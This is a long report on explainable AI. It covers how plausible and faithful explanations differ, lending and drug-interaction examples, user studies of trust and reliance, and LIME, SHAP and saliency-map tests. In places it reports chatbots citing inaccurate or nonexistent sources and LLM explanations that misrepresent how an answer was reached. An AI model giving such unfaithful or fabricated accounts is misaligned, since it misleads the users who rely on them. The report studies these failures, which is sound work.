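# Verifiable model interpretability and explanations made for users

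## What is the difference between explaining a model to users and checking how it works?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its explanations range from one sentence in a bank's refusal letter to a research group's map of the mechanisms inside a language model. The sentence is successful if the customer understands it and can act on it, while the map has to hold up in an experiment that could have shown it to be wrong. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other, and much of the trouble with the word "explainable" comes from treating a reader's satisfaction as proof that the explanation is correct.

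### Models, weights and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that calculates output numbers from input numbers. The calculation also depends on another set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Developers write the training procedure but not the rule it produces.

A very small model shows what weights do. Suppose a lender gives each applicant 2 points per 10,000 of yearly income (pro rata, so 5,000 earns 1 point), takes off 3 points for each missed payment, takes off 4 if the applicant's postcode is on a list of flagged areas, and approves anyone with 5 points or more. With income x in tens of thousands, m missed payments, and f equal to 1 for a flagged postcode and 0 otherwise:

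score = 2x − 3m − 4f, and the lender approves if the score is at least 5.

The weights are 2, −3 and −4, and anyone can read them because each belongs to one named thing. A large language model has billions of weights, and almost none of them belongs to anything with a name. The input passes through many layers of arithmetic, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Each list, called an activation, represents the model's internal state at one point in its computation. A developer can print out every weight and activation, but the printout would be nearly useless because the effect of any one number depends on a great many others. A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, notes that millions of parameters do not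 usually amount to an intelligible account of how a system decides.

Such a model is commonly called a "black box", a phrase with two meanings. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses it both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. The ISO/IEC draft calls the first an "opaque box" and the second a "closed box". If the lender keeps its three weights secret, its model is closed, even though it is simple enough to calculate by hand. A language model whose weights anyone can download is open but still opaque. Opacity also depends on who is looking. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether a model is opaque to its developers, to experts in the field where it is used, and to lay users.

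### Two words without settled meanings

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency, Broniatowski (2021) traces interest in programs that can explain their conclusions to the expert systems of the 1980s. Rudin dates research on interpretable machine learning to at least the early 1990s. The label "explainable AI" took hold in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set up a programme under that name. According to Afroogh and colleagues, the programme's central aim was calibrated trust, meaning that users should rely on a system as much as it deserves and no more. That is a sensible aim, but measuring users' trust does not show whether the explanation that produced it was true. Rudin criticised the programme's announcement for including a chart, not based on any data,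 that showed models becoming less explainable as they became more accurate.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reviewed the research literature and found no agreed meaning for "interpretability". Some researchers wanted it for trust, others for fairness or for clues about cause and effect. Lipton sorted the proposals into two groups, transparency and post-hoc interpretation. Transparency concerns how the model works. It can mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians can prove things about how the training procedure behaves. Post-hoc interpretation tells people something useful about a model without necessarily showing how it works. Lipton observed that humans offer only this second kind when they explain their decisions, and that the process that produces their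 reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Lipton also asked how the explanations that European law was then about to require could be "proven correct and not merely appeasing".

Later authors tried to distinguish "interpretation" from "explanation", but they gave the words nearly opposite meanings. Rudin, who wants interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, defines an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted so that it is useful to people or consistent with what they know about the subject. An "explanation", in the usage Rudin describes and dislikes, is a second model built afterwards to copy most of the first one's behaviour. For Broniatowski, an explanation describes the mechanism behind an output, while an interpretation tells the user what the output means for the decision at hand. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the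 explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. An engineer who wants to know what happened inside the machine therefore needs interpretability in Rudin's terms but an explanation in Broniatowski's. A draft taxonomy that NIST published in October 2021 agreed with Broniatowski.

NIST's August 2020 draft principles for explainable AI list understandable explanations and correct explanations as separate requirements, so a system can meet one and miss the other. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) reports that the draft asked that a system give evidence or reasons for every output, that individual users can understand the explanation, and that the explanation correctly reflect the process behind the output. A fourth principle concerned the limits of the system's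 knowledge. NIST published the final version in September 2021.

The final specification that ISO/IEC issued in September 2025 describes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and makes "explainability" the umbrella term. It defines explainability as the property that enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. In the March ISO/IEC draft, a reason may be a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, or a justification, which is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, with no assumption about what affected it. Either one counts as an explanation when put into understandable form. Read literally, the draft allows a system to count as explainable based on reasons that played no part in its behaviour.

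The terminology is still unsettled. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) recall a 2017 House of Lords review whose expert witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and Afroogh and colleagues still found no consistent usage in 2026. This report therefore follows Lipton's advice and fixes a meaning for each term it uses. A *user-facing explanation* is an account of an AI system's output, written or displayed for someone who uses the system or is affected by it. A *verifiable claim* is a statement about a model that some test could show to be false. "Interpretability" on its own means the study of how models work. The first two categories can overlap, as in a refusal letter made up of verifiable claims.

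### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to the person who reads it. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what the model did to reach its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticizes many researchers for measuring plausibility and reporting it as faithfulness. In one of its examples, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasoning the model didn't use, which may well be worse than having no explanation.

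Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot show whether it is faithful to the model. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the words or pixels a human expert would have picked is no better, because that rewards it for matching what the model *should* have done, even though a faithful explanation of a bad decision should look wrong.

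Explanations can help people make better decisions without accurately describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to show what mattered to the model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their performance improves, even though every highlight is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents what the model relied on. For this reason, some authors now list usefulness as a separate quality. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, scores explanations on plausibility, faithfulness and utility separately.

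Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has formally defined "what the model did". Jacovi and Goldberg found three working assumptions behind the existing tests: that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions, that a model reasons alike about similar inputs if and only if it makes similar decisions about them, and that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently. All three are questionable. For example, a table listing the lender's decision for every possible applicant would always agree with the lender's formula, but using it would involve no adding up of points. The assumptions are more useful for showing that an explanation is unfaithful than for showing that it is faithful. Since any explanation simplifies, a determined tester will nearly always find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed treating faithfulness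 as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

They did not say how much is enough. Rudin had already argued against accepting partial agreement. If a copy of the model agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person given an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. This objection is strongest when the only figure available is an average, and weaker when someone can test the particular statement they were given.

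### Claims that a test can refute

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, call a claim about a model verifiable if there is a method for determining whether it accurately describes the model's behaviour, and if the intended audience accepts that method as "epistemically adequate". Mathematical proof and experiment both qualify. They separate the claim from the evidence for it. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by keeping the heart rate down, and a pharmacologist can check the trials behind that statement. Similarly, a lay reader can understand a plain sentence about a model, and anyone who wants to check it can examine the evidence. They also distinguish an *explainable* model, for which a full and verified explanation exists in principle, from an *explained* one, for which someone has produced that explanation.

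*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower definition, which doesn't refer to an audience. A claim is "directly model-verifiable" when some concrete query to the model settles whether it is true. For example, the claim "With this input changed in this way, the model will choose action *a*" is true exactly when running the model on the changed input yields *a*.

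The narrow definition gives clearer verdicts but covers fewer claims. For example, a single run could refute the claim that the lender's model never rewards a missed payment, but no practical number of runs could prove it. The weight of −3 proves it immediately. Merry and colleagues allow for that kind of proof, but their approach is weak because it depends on the audience, and a company's board might accept a polished demonstration as adequate evidence. The definition adopted above requires only a test that the claim could fail, regardless of the audience. Kim and colleagues also use this idea, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a claim earns credit by surviving a test that could have contradicted it. Their tests have three possible verdicts, refuted, corroborated or inconclusive, and an inconclusive claim is not presented as verified.

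Kim and colleagues also compared explanations produced with and without these tests. They trained three programs to play Crafter, an open-world survival game. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. A language model then answered 41 questions about why the programs acted as they did or what they would do next. To score each answer, the researchers had a language model use it to make five predictions about how the program would act in altered situations, then ran the program to check them. When the model writing the explanations had analysis tools but its claims were not checked, the explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, and 17 per cent of the predictions came true. Having the model reflect on its draft and rewrite it raised that to 18 per cent. When the system split each draft into separate claims, tested them on the program and dropped or rewrote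 those that failed, 46 per cent of the predictions came true and fluency was 0.97.

A language model gave the fluency scores, and no human readers were involved. Because each explanation produced its own predictions, the 46 per cent is useful for ranking methods but should not be taken as the share of true statements. Still, the explanations that were mostly wrong read as well as the better ones.

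### One refusal and several explanations of it

An applicant to the lender earns 40,000, has missed no payments and lives in a flagged postcode. The score is 8 − 0 − 4 = 4, one point short, so the lender refuses the application. How might the lender explain this in its letter to the applicant?

"You missed payments" is false, because the applicant's record shows no missed payments and that part of the formula contributed nothing. It is still plausible to anyone who has not seen the record, because people expect lenders to give reasons like this. A fluent statement of this kind, with no basis in the input or in the model's computation, is a *confabulation*.

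"An income 5,000 higher would have been enough" is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. Checking it requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input or an internal state to see whether the output changes as predicted. If the income is raised to 45,000 and nothing else changes, the score is 9 − 4 = 5 and the lender approves the loan, so the statement is true. It may be the most useful thing the letter could tell an applicant who expects a pay rise. But it omits the effect of the postcode. With no missed payments, an applicant in a flagged area needs an income of 45,000 to get the loan, while one across the boundary needs 25,000. No reader could work out this 20,000 difference from the letter.

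"Your postcode was flagged" is also true. Readers will take it to mean that the flag made the difference, and here an intervention confirms that it did, since removing the flag raises the score to 8. For a flagged applicant earning 20,000, the sentence would still be true, but its implication would be false, because the lender would refuse that person with the flag (a score of 0) or without it (a score of 4). Even for the original applicant, the sentence is incomplete, because it omits that a higher income would have outweighed the flag.

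A complete explanation consists of the formula, the pass mark and the applicant's three values. Every true statement above follows from these, and the formula and pass mark also determine the decision on any other applicant. A list of the relevant factors is incomplete because, as Merry and colleagues stress, knowing what each part does not tell you how the parts combine. Suppose the flag halved the score instead of taking off 4 points. The applicant would still score 4, the lender would still refuse, and a letter naming income and postcode would read the same. But an income of 45,000 would now score only 4.5, so the promise about 5,000 more would be false. Merry and colleagues also note that an explanation can be fully valid for a model that is wrong about the world. The formula does not show whether people in flagged postcodes default more often, or whether it is fair to hold their address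 against them.

The lender's formula is an *inherently interpretable model*, which is built so that people can directly follow its computation, or a stated part of it. For other models, people use a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One common kind is *feature attribution*, which scores each input for its share in the output. For this applicant, the natural scores are +8 for income, 0 for missed payments and −4 for the postcode, and they are easy to find because the formula only adds. Other interpretability methods use a *substitute model*, a more readable model that researchers train to imitate the original. For example, the rule "Refuse everyone in a flagged postcode, approve everyone else" might match the lender's decisions nine times in ten, but it would still wrongly predict a refusal for a resident of a flagged area who earns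 60,000 and has missed no payments.

Language models have two more kinds of explanation. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text the model writes before its answer. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. Researchers can then compare the rebuilt activation with the original.

No one can yet write an explanation of a model with billions of weights that is both complete and readable. A partial explanation can still be true, but it matters a great deal whether someone has tested it and whether readers know what it leaves out.

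### Who needs an explanation, and for what

How much an explanation can leave out depends on who is asking for it. According to ISO/IEC's list, developers want to find and fix bugs, and users want to decide how much to rely on a system. People affected by a decision may want to challenge it. Lipton argued that they then need reasons stated as falsifiable claims and a way to get the decision changed if those claims are false.

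| Who | What the explanation is for | What would serve in the lending case |
|---|---|---|
| User (the loan officer) | Deciding how far to rely on the output | That the score rests on three facts and ignores everything else about the applicant |
| Affected person (the applicant) | Understanding the decision, contesting it, or getting a different one next time | That the postcode cost 4 points, and that 5,000 more income would have been enough |
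| Developer | Finding and fixing faults | The full formula, with the values that went into it |
| Auditor | Checking the system against a rule or a claim | The income thresholds of 45,000 and 25,000 on either side of the postcode boundary, from runs the auditor can repeat |

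## Can users tell a true explanation from an empty one?

An applicant who gets the lender's refusal letter cannot run the lender's model, so they can judge the letter only by how it reads. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on people in roughly that position since the 1970s. Participants often accepted explanations that contained no information, and often followed bad advice more readily when it came with an explanation. Exceptions to both findings help to show when an explanation is worth having.

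### Reasons with nothing in them

The usual starting point is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use the copier at a New York graduate school and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and a third group a reason that is true of anyone at a copier ("because I have to make copies"), which Langer and her colleagues called "placebic". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

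| Who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was large. Later writers tend to overlook the result for large favours. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), for instance, cite the study in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* as evidence that the human bar for a good explanation is "shockingly low".

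The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that the data support even the result in the first row. In a blog post, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), he pools the two rows and gets agreement rates of 37.5 per cent with no reason, 50 per cent with an empty one and 62.5 per cent with a real one. The gap between no reason and an empty one is 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 11. Folkes tried variations on the experiment in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), and two of the studies failed to reproduce the original result, though they used different wordings. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one most people have taken from the copier experiment.

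The first test on software, reported in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), was smaller still, with 30 people. They used a phone app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten read about calories and nutritional values and saw how certain the system was. Two people in the first group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who had the empty explanations and all ten who had the detailed ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

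With ten people to a group, these numbers are only suggestive. The app was also a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so its "real" explanations, though more informative than the empty ones, described a calculation that never took place. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they did so because the system was so certain.

A larger study measured separately whether people liked an explanation and whether they learned from it. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people in the US to pick the best age for imaginary people to start claiming a Social Security pension. During ten practice cases, one group of 63 saw only the right answers. A second group also read statements that repeated the answer, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group got a reason, for example that this person has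 a long lifespan and so should wait for higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

The average test error was 2.87 years with no explanations, 3.05 with empty ones and 2.52 with useful ones. Participants who got useful explanations did clearly better than those who got empty ones. They also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than participants who got no explanations, though the difference in average error between those two groups fell just short of significance. Yet the two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them. They may have noticed some difference in how much the explanations helped, but the study was too small to tell.

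Other experiments found people harder to fool. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any of three classifiers, and they lowered it for the most accurate one. Participants had little trust in the classifier that was right 3 per cent of the time, whatever explanation came with it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and paired an AI's predictions with plausible but unfaithful explanations. Participants tended to rely on their own intuitions, and those who saw the unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI.

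By contrast, *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) had 162 people use an unreliable system on a task whose results are hard to judge. Those who saw its potentially misleading explanations trusted it significantly more than those who saw only its predictions. Perhaps users' ability to tell depends on having something of their own to check the explanation against, such as an opinion about a song or the experience of watching a classifier get nearly everything wrong.

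### Spotting a model's mistakes

An explanation might still be useful if it helps people notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a model simple enough to show in full. Over four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a weighted sum of facts about the apartment, a formula much like the lender's. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The formula used two facts in some versions and eight in others, but the predictions were the same for everyone.

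This explanation was completely faithful because the formula on the screen was the model. People who saw the two-fact formula became better at predicting its output. They did not follow it any more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The formula also priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see the weights corrected that price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

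In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, but disappeared again for people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers' best guess is that people busy with a table of weights are overloaded with information and overlook the odd apartment next to it. But the researchers, who had a reason to look for errors, had used the same weights to find the model's weak spot. They saw how much a bathroom added to the predicted price and designed the apartment accordingly.

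Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help a person and a model do better together than either does alone. Many earlier papers had reported that explanations improve people's decisions, but in nearly all of them the model was much better than the people, and the model alone would have done better than the two together. In one study of deceptive reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the model alone 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent, so anything that made people defer to the model would have raised the joint score.

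Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The study recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed the task in each condition. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent and the model scored 84. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted scored 88. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing the answer and confidence alone.

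That flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes themselves.

### Do the older results hold for chatbots?

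Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. These explanations are fluent arguments for the answer, and don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then ran a preregistered experiment on 308 others. In the experiment, participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model, Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance so they could vary whether the answer was correct, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources.

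Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as in the older studies. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so something else about those three questions could account for this last finding.

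Many newer models also show a long reasoning text or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Few of the graduates could solve the problems themselves. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw something different next to the answer.

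| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments both raise acceptance regardless of whether the answer is right. Their figures support this only for the one-sided argument, and only weakly. The reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between any two has a standard error of about 7 points. For wrong answers, no group differed from the first by much more than 7 points. Showing arguments for and against looks promising, but it needs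 a larger trial.

The older result therefore seems to hold for ordinary chatbot explanations, but there is still little evidence on displayed reasoning. *Trust Me on This* (2026) also gave participants pairs of responses from systems that look up documents before answering, and found that participants did not always trust the better response.

### When checking is cheap

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a simple theory of why the results are so mixed. They argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose a model reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding its factors by hand takes a while, but checking the explanation "83 times 97" takes one multiplication, which would also expose a wrong pair of factors. When the explanation is a set of highlighted words in a beer review, the reader still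 has to read the review to check the answer. Fok and Weld think most tasks are more like the review, and that no method of explanation will change this.

Their theory fits the chatbot results fairly well. Opening a source takes less effort than researching the question from scratch, and a reader can catch a contradiction without looking anything up. But these checks help only if people make them, and Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on the links. They also mention studies in which chatbots cited sources that were inaccurate or did not exist.

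In such cases, the reader verifies the answer. Multiplying 83 by 97 shows that 8,051 is not prime, even if the model only guessed. That is enough for someone who only wants the right answer, and objecting that the explanation is unfaithful would be pedantic.

Explanations can also be useful for purposes other than catching errors. The Social Security explanations taught people something they could apply to new cases. Other uses, such as appealing a decision, do require the explanation to be true of the model. Suppose the lender turns someone down over a missed payment that it recorded by mistake. The applicant can get the record corrected if the letter gives the missed payment as the reason, but will appeal on the wrong grounds if it gives the postcode instead, however convincingly.

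### True accounts that nobody can use

Some researchers think the field worries too much about faithfulness. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, using software that detects fake product reviews as their example. The standard explanation highlights the words that most influenced the program's verdict. But fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so even accurate highlights tend to mark statistical patterns that mean nothing to a shopper.

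Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews. The interviewees looked for details of real experience, a coherent story and believable emotion. The researchers then built these cues into instructions for a language model, which wrote explanations in ordinary prose. The 166 participants in a comparison study found the prose better than highlighted words for understanding, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and help with the decision.

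The complaint about the highlights is fair. A true explanation doesn't help users who cannot make sense of it, and the apartment experiments showed that even a perfectly true one can hinder them. But the proposed solution is riskier. An explanation built around the cues people already use will sound right to them whether or not the detector used those cues, and the ratings would not reveal the difference. Naveed and colleagues warn that free-form explanations can over-persuade, yet they also count persuasiveness among the advantages of theirs. It would be safer to write the plain sentence for the shopper and then test it on the detector, for instance by removing the personal details from a review to see whether the verdict changes. The shopper need not run that test, just as the patient in Merry and colleagues' example need not read the drug trials.

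### What satisfaction, trust and accuracy scores measure

Satisfaction ratings reflect how people feel about an explanation and, to some extent, about their own performance. In the Social Security study, people who made smaller errors gave higher ratings to the practice session and to how well the explanations explained, whichever kind of explanation they had received. People can even judge answers less accurately when they feel helped. When participants in Palod and colleagues' study called a reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 56 per cent of the time. When they called the text unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 67 per cent of the time.

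Trust questionnaires measure an attitude towards the system. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied software that chooses which settings to try next, and found that explanations as rules, pictures or plain language all raised the total trust score. Higher trust is good only if the software deserves it. Comparing an explanation with no explanation also cannot show that its content raised trust, which is why Eiband and colleagues recommended using an empty explanation as the baseline. People also do not always act on the trust they report. In the first apartment experiment, participants said they were more confident in the visible two-fact formula than in the hidden eight-fact one, but their own estimates were no closer to the visible formula's estimates.

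Task accuracy is a tougher measure, because there is a right answer to compare with. But it measures how good the final decisions were, not whether an explanation described the model. In some conditions, Bansal and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, choosing the phrases in a review that best supported each verdict without regard to what the model had used. Participants were about as accurate with these explanations as with highlights computed from the model, and they liked the human-written ones better.

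Better questionnaires would not fix this. If the model were replaced with another that reached the same answers by a different route, and everything on the screen stayed the same, participants' satisfaction, trust and accuracy would not change, but an explanation that used to be true might now be false. Palod and colleagues' study came close to running this experiment. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek R1 had given its answers. Participants said that 83 per cent of these arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 57 per cent of the reasoning texts that R1 itself had produced. R1's texts may or may not describe its computation, but the arguments certainly came from a model that had no part in it.

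Asking users to predict the model's output comes closer to testing faithfulness, because their predictions can be checked against what the model does. But the score depends on the reader as well as the explanation. In the first two apartment experiments, participants who saw the full eight-fact formula predicted the model's output less accurately than any other group given a model, even though the formula was the model itself.

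## Do scores of feature importance report what a model computes?

Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is true of the model, so someone has to test it on the model. Most products sold as "explainable AI" rely on feature attribution, which scores each feature of an input (a word, a pixel, a patient's age). The right scores are obvious for a model that only adds, like the lender's, but most models that need explaining do more than add, and their results can be divided among the features in several reasonable ways.

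### How the methods calculate their scores

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts a patient's chance of relapse using only whether the patient takes drug A and whether they take drug B. Half of the patients take each drug, and taking one is independent of taking the other. The model's predictions are as follows.

| | Without drug B | With drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Without drug A | 16% | 4% |
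| With drug A | 8% | 12% |

Each drug helps on its own, but the two interfere with each other. A patient who takes both has a predicted risk of 12 per cent. Running the model again gives 4 per cent without drug A and 8 per cent without drug B, so each drug raises the predicted risk for this patient.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which works on any model because it only needs to run it. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts at random, such as words from a text or patches from a picture, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs. This sum is a small substitute model that is meant to hold only near the case in question. LIME looks for the sum g that minimises

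Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the original model, z runs over the altered copies, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original input. A cap on the number of parts with a non-zero weight keeps the result readable, and the weights are the explanation.

For the patient on both drugs, the only possible copies are the four cells of the table. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives drug A a weight of 0 and drug B a weight of −4, as if B protected the patient. If LIME counts almost only the closest copies, A's weight approaches +8 and B's approaches +4. Somebody has to choose how quickly π falls with distance, and here that choice determines whether drug B seems to help or harm. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful weighted sum when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They also noted that LIME can estimate how well its sum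 fits the copies, and that the user could see this estimate.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their values from this input and all the others vary as they do across the data. With d features, the score of feature j is

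φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. In other words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the output at the moment when it reveals j.

For the patient on both drugs, the average output is 10 with nothing revealed, (8 + 12)/2 = 10 with only drug A revealed, (4 + 12)/2 = 8 with only drug B revealed, and 12 with both. There are two possible orders, so

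score of A = ½ (10 − 10) + ½ (12 − 8) = 2

score of B = ½ (8 − 10) + ½ (12 − 10) = 0

The scores add up to 2, the difference between this patient's 12 per cent and the average of 10. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method of explaining an output as a sum of scores has a certain set of desirable properties, but those may not be the properties a reader needs. For example, stopping drug B would cut the predicted risk by a third, but the drug scores zero because a change of −2 in one order cancels a change of +2 in the other.

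*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule for a cancer trial had no effect on the trial's survival result. That may be true of those rules, but it doesn't follow from the scores.

For images, importance scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that matter most. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented an early example. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a label such as "bird" would change if one pixel changed very slightly. These maps tend to look noisy, and later methods produce cleaner ones. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at steps between a blank image and the real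 one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer (a late stage of its image processing) instead of individual pixels.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A saliency map for a photo of a bird usually highlights the bird, and viewers naturally conclude that the network relied on the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. It compared the maps for trained image classifiers before and after their weights were replaced with random numbers. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change a great deal.

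The researchers randomised each network in stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid, Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird was still visible after several stages, but the correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost immediately when the researchers included the scores' signs. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the photo is visible in the map whatever the gradients are.

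In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network, and its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

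*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, showed that whether a method passes depends on the task. It used pictures that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and networks trained to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the answer, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Both it and the plain gradient passed. The original test may be too strict when a picture contains a single object, since almost any map of such a picture will outline the object. Guided backpropagation's failure in 2018 therefore shows that a convincing map of an ordinary photo is poor evidence about the network, but not that the method is useless everywhere.

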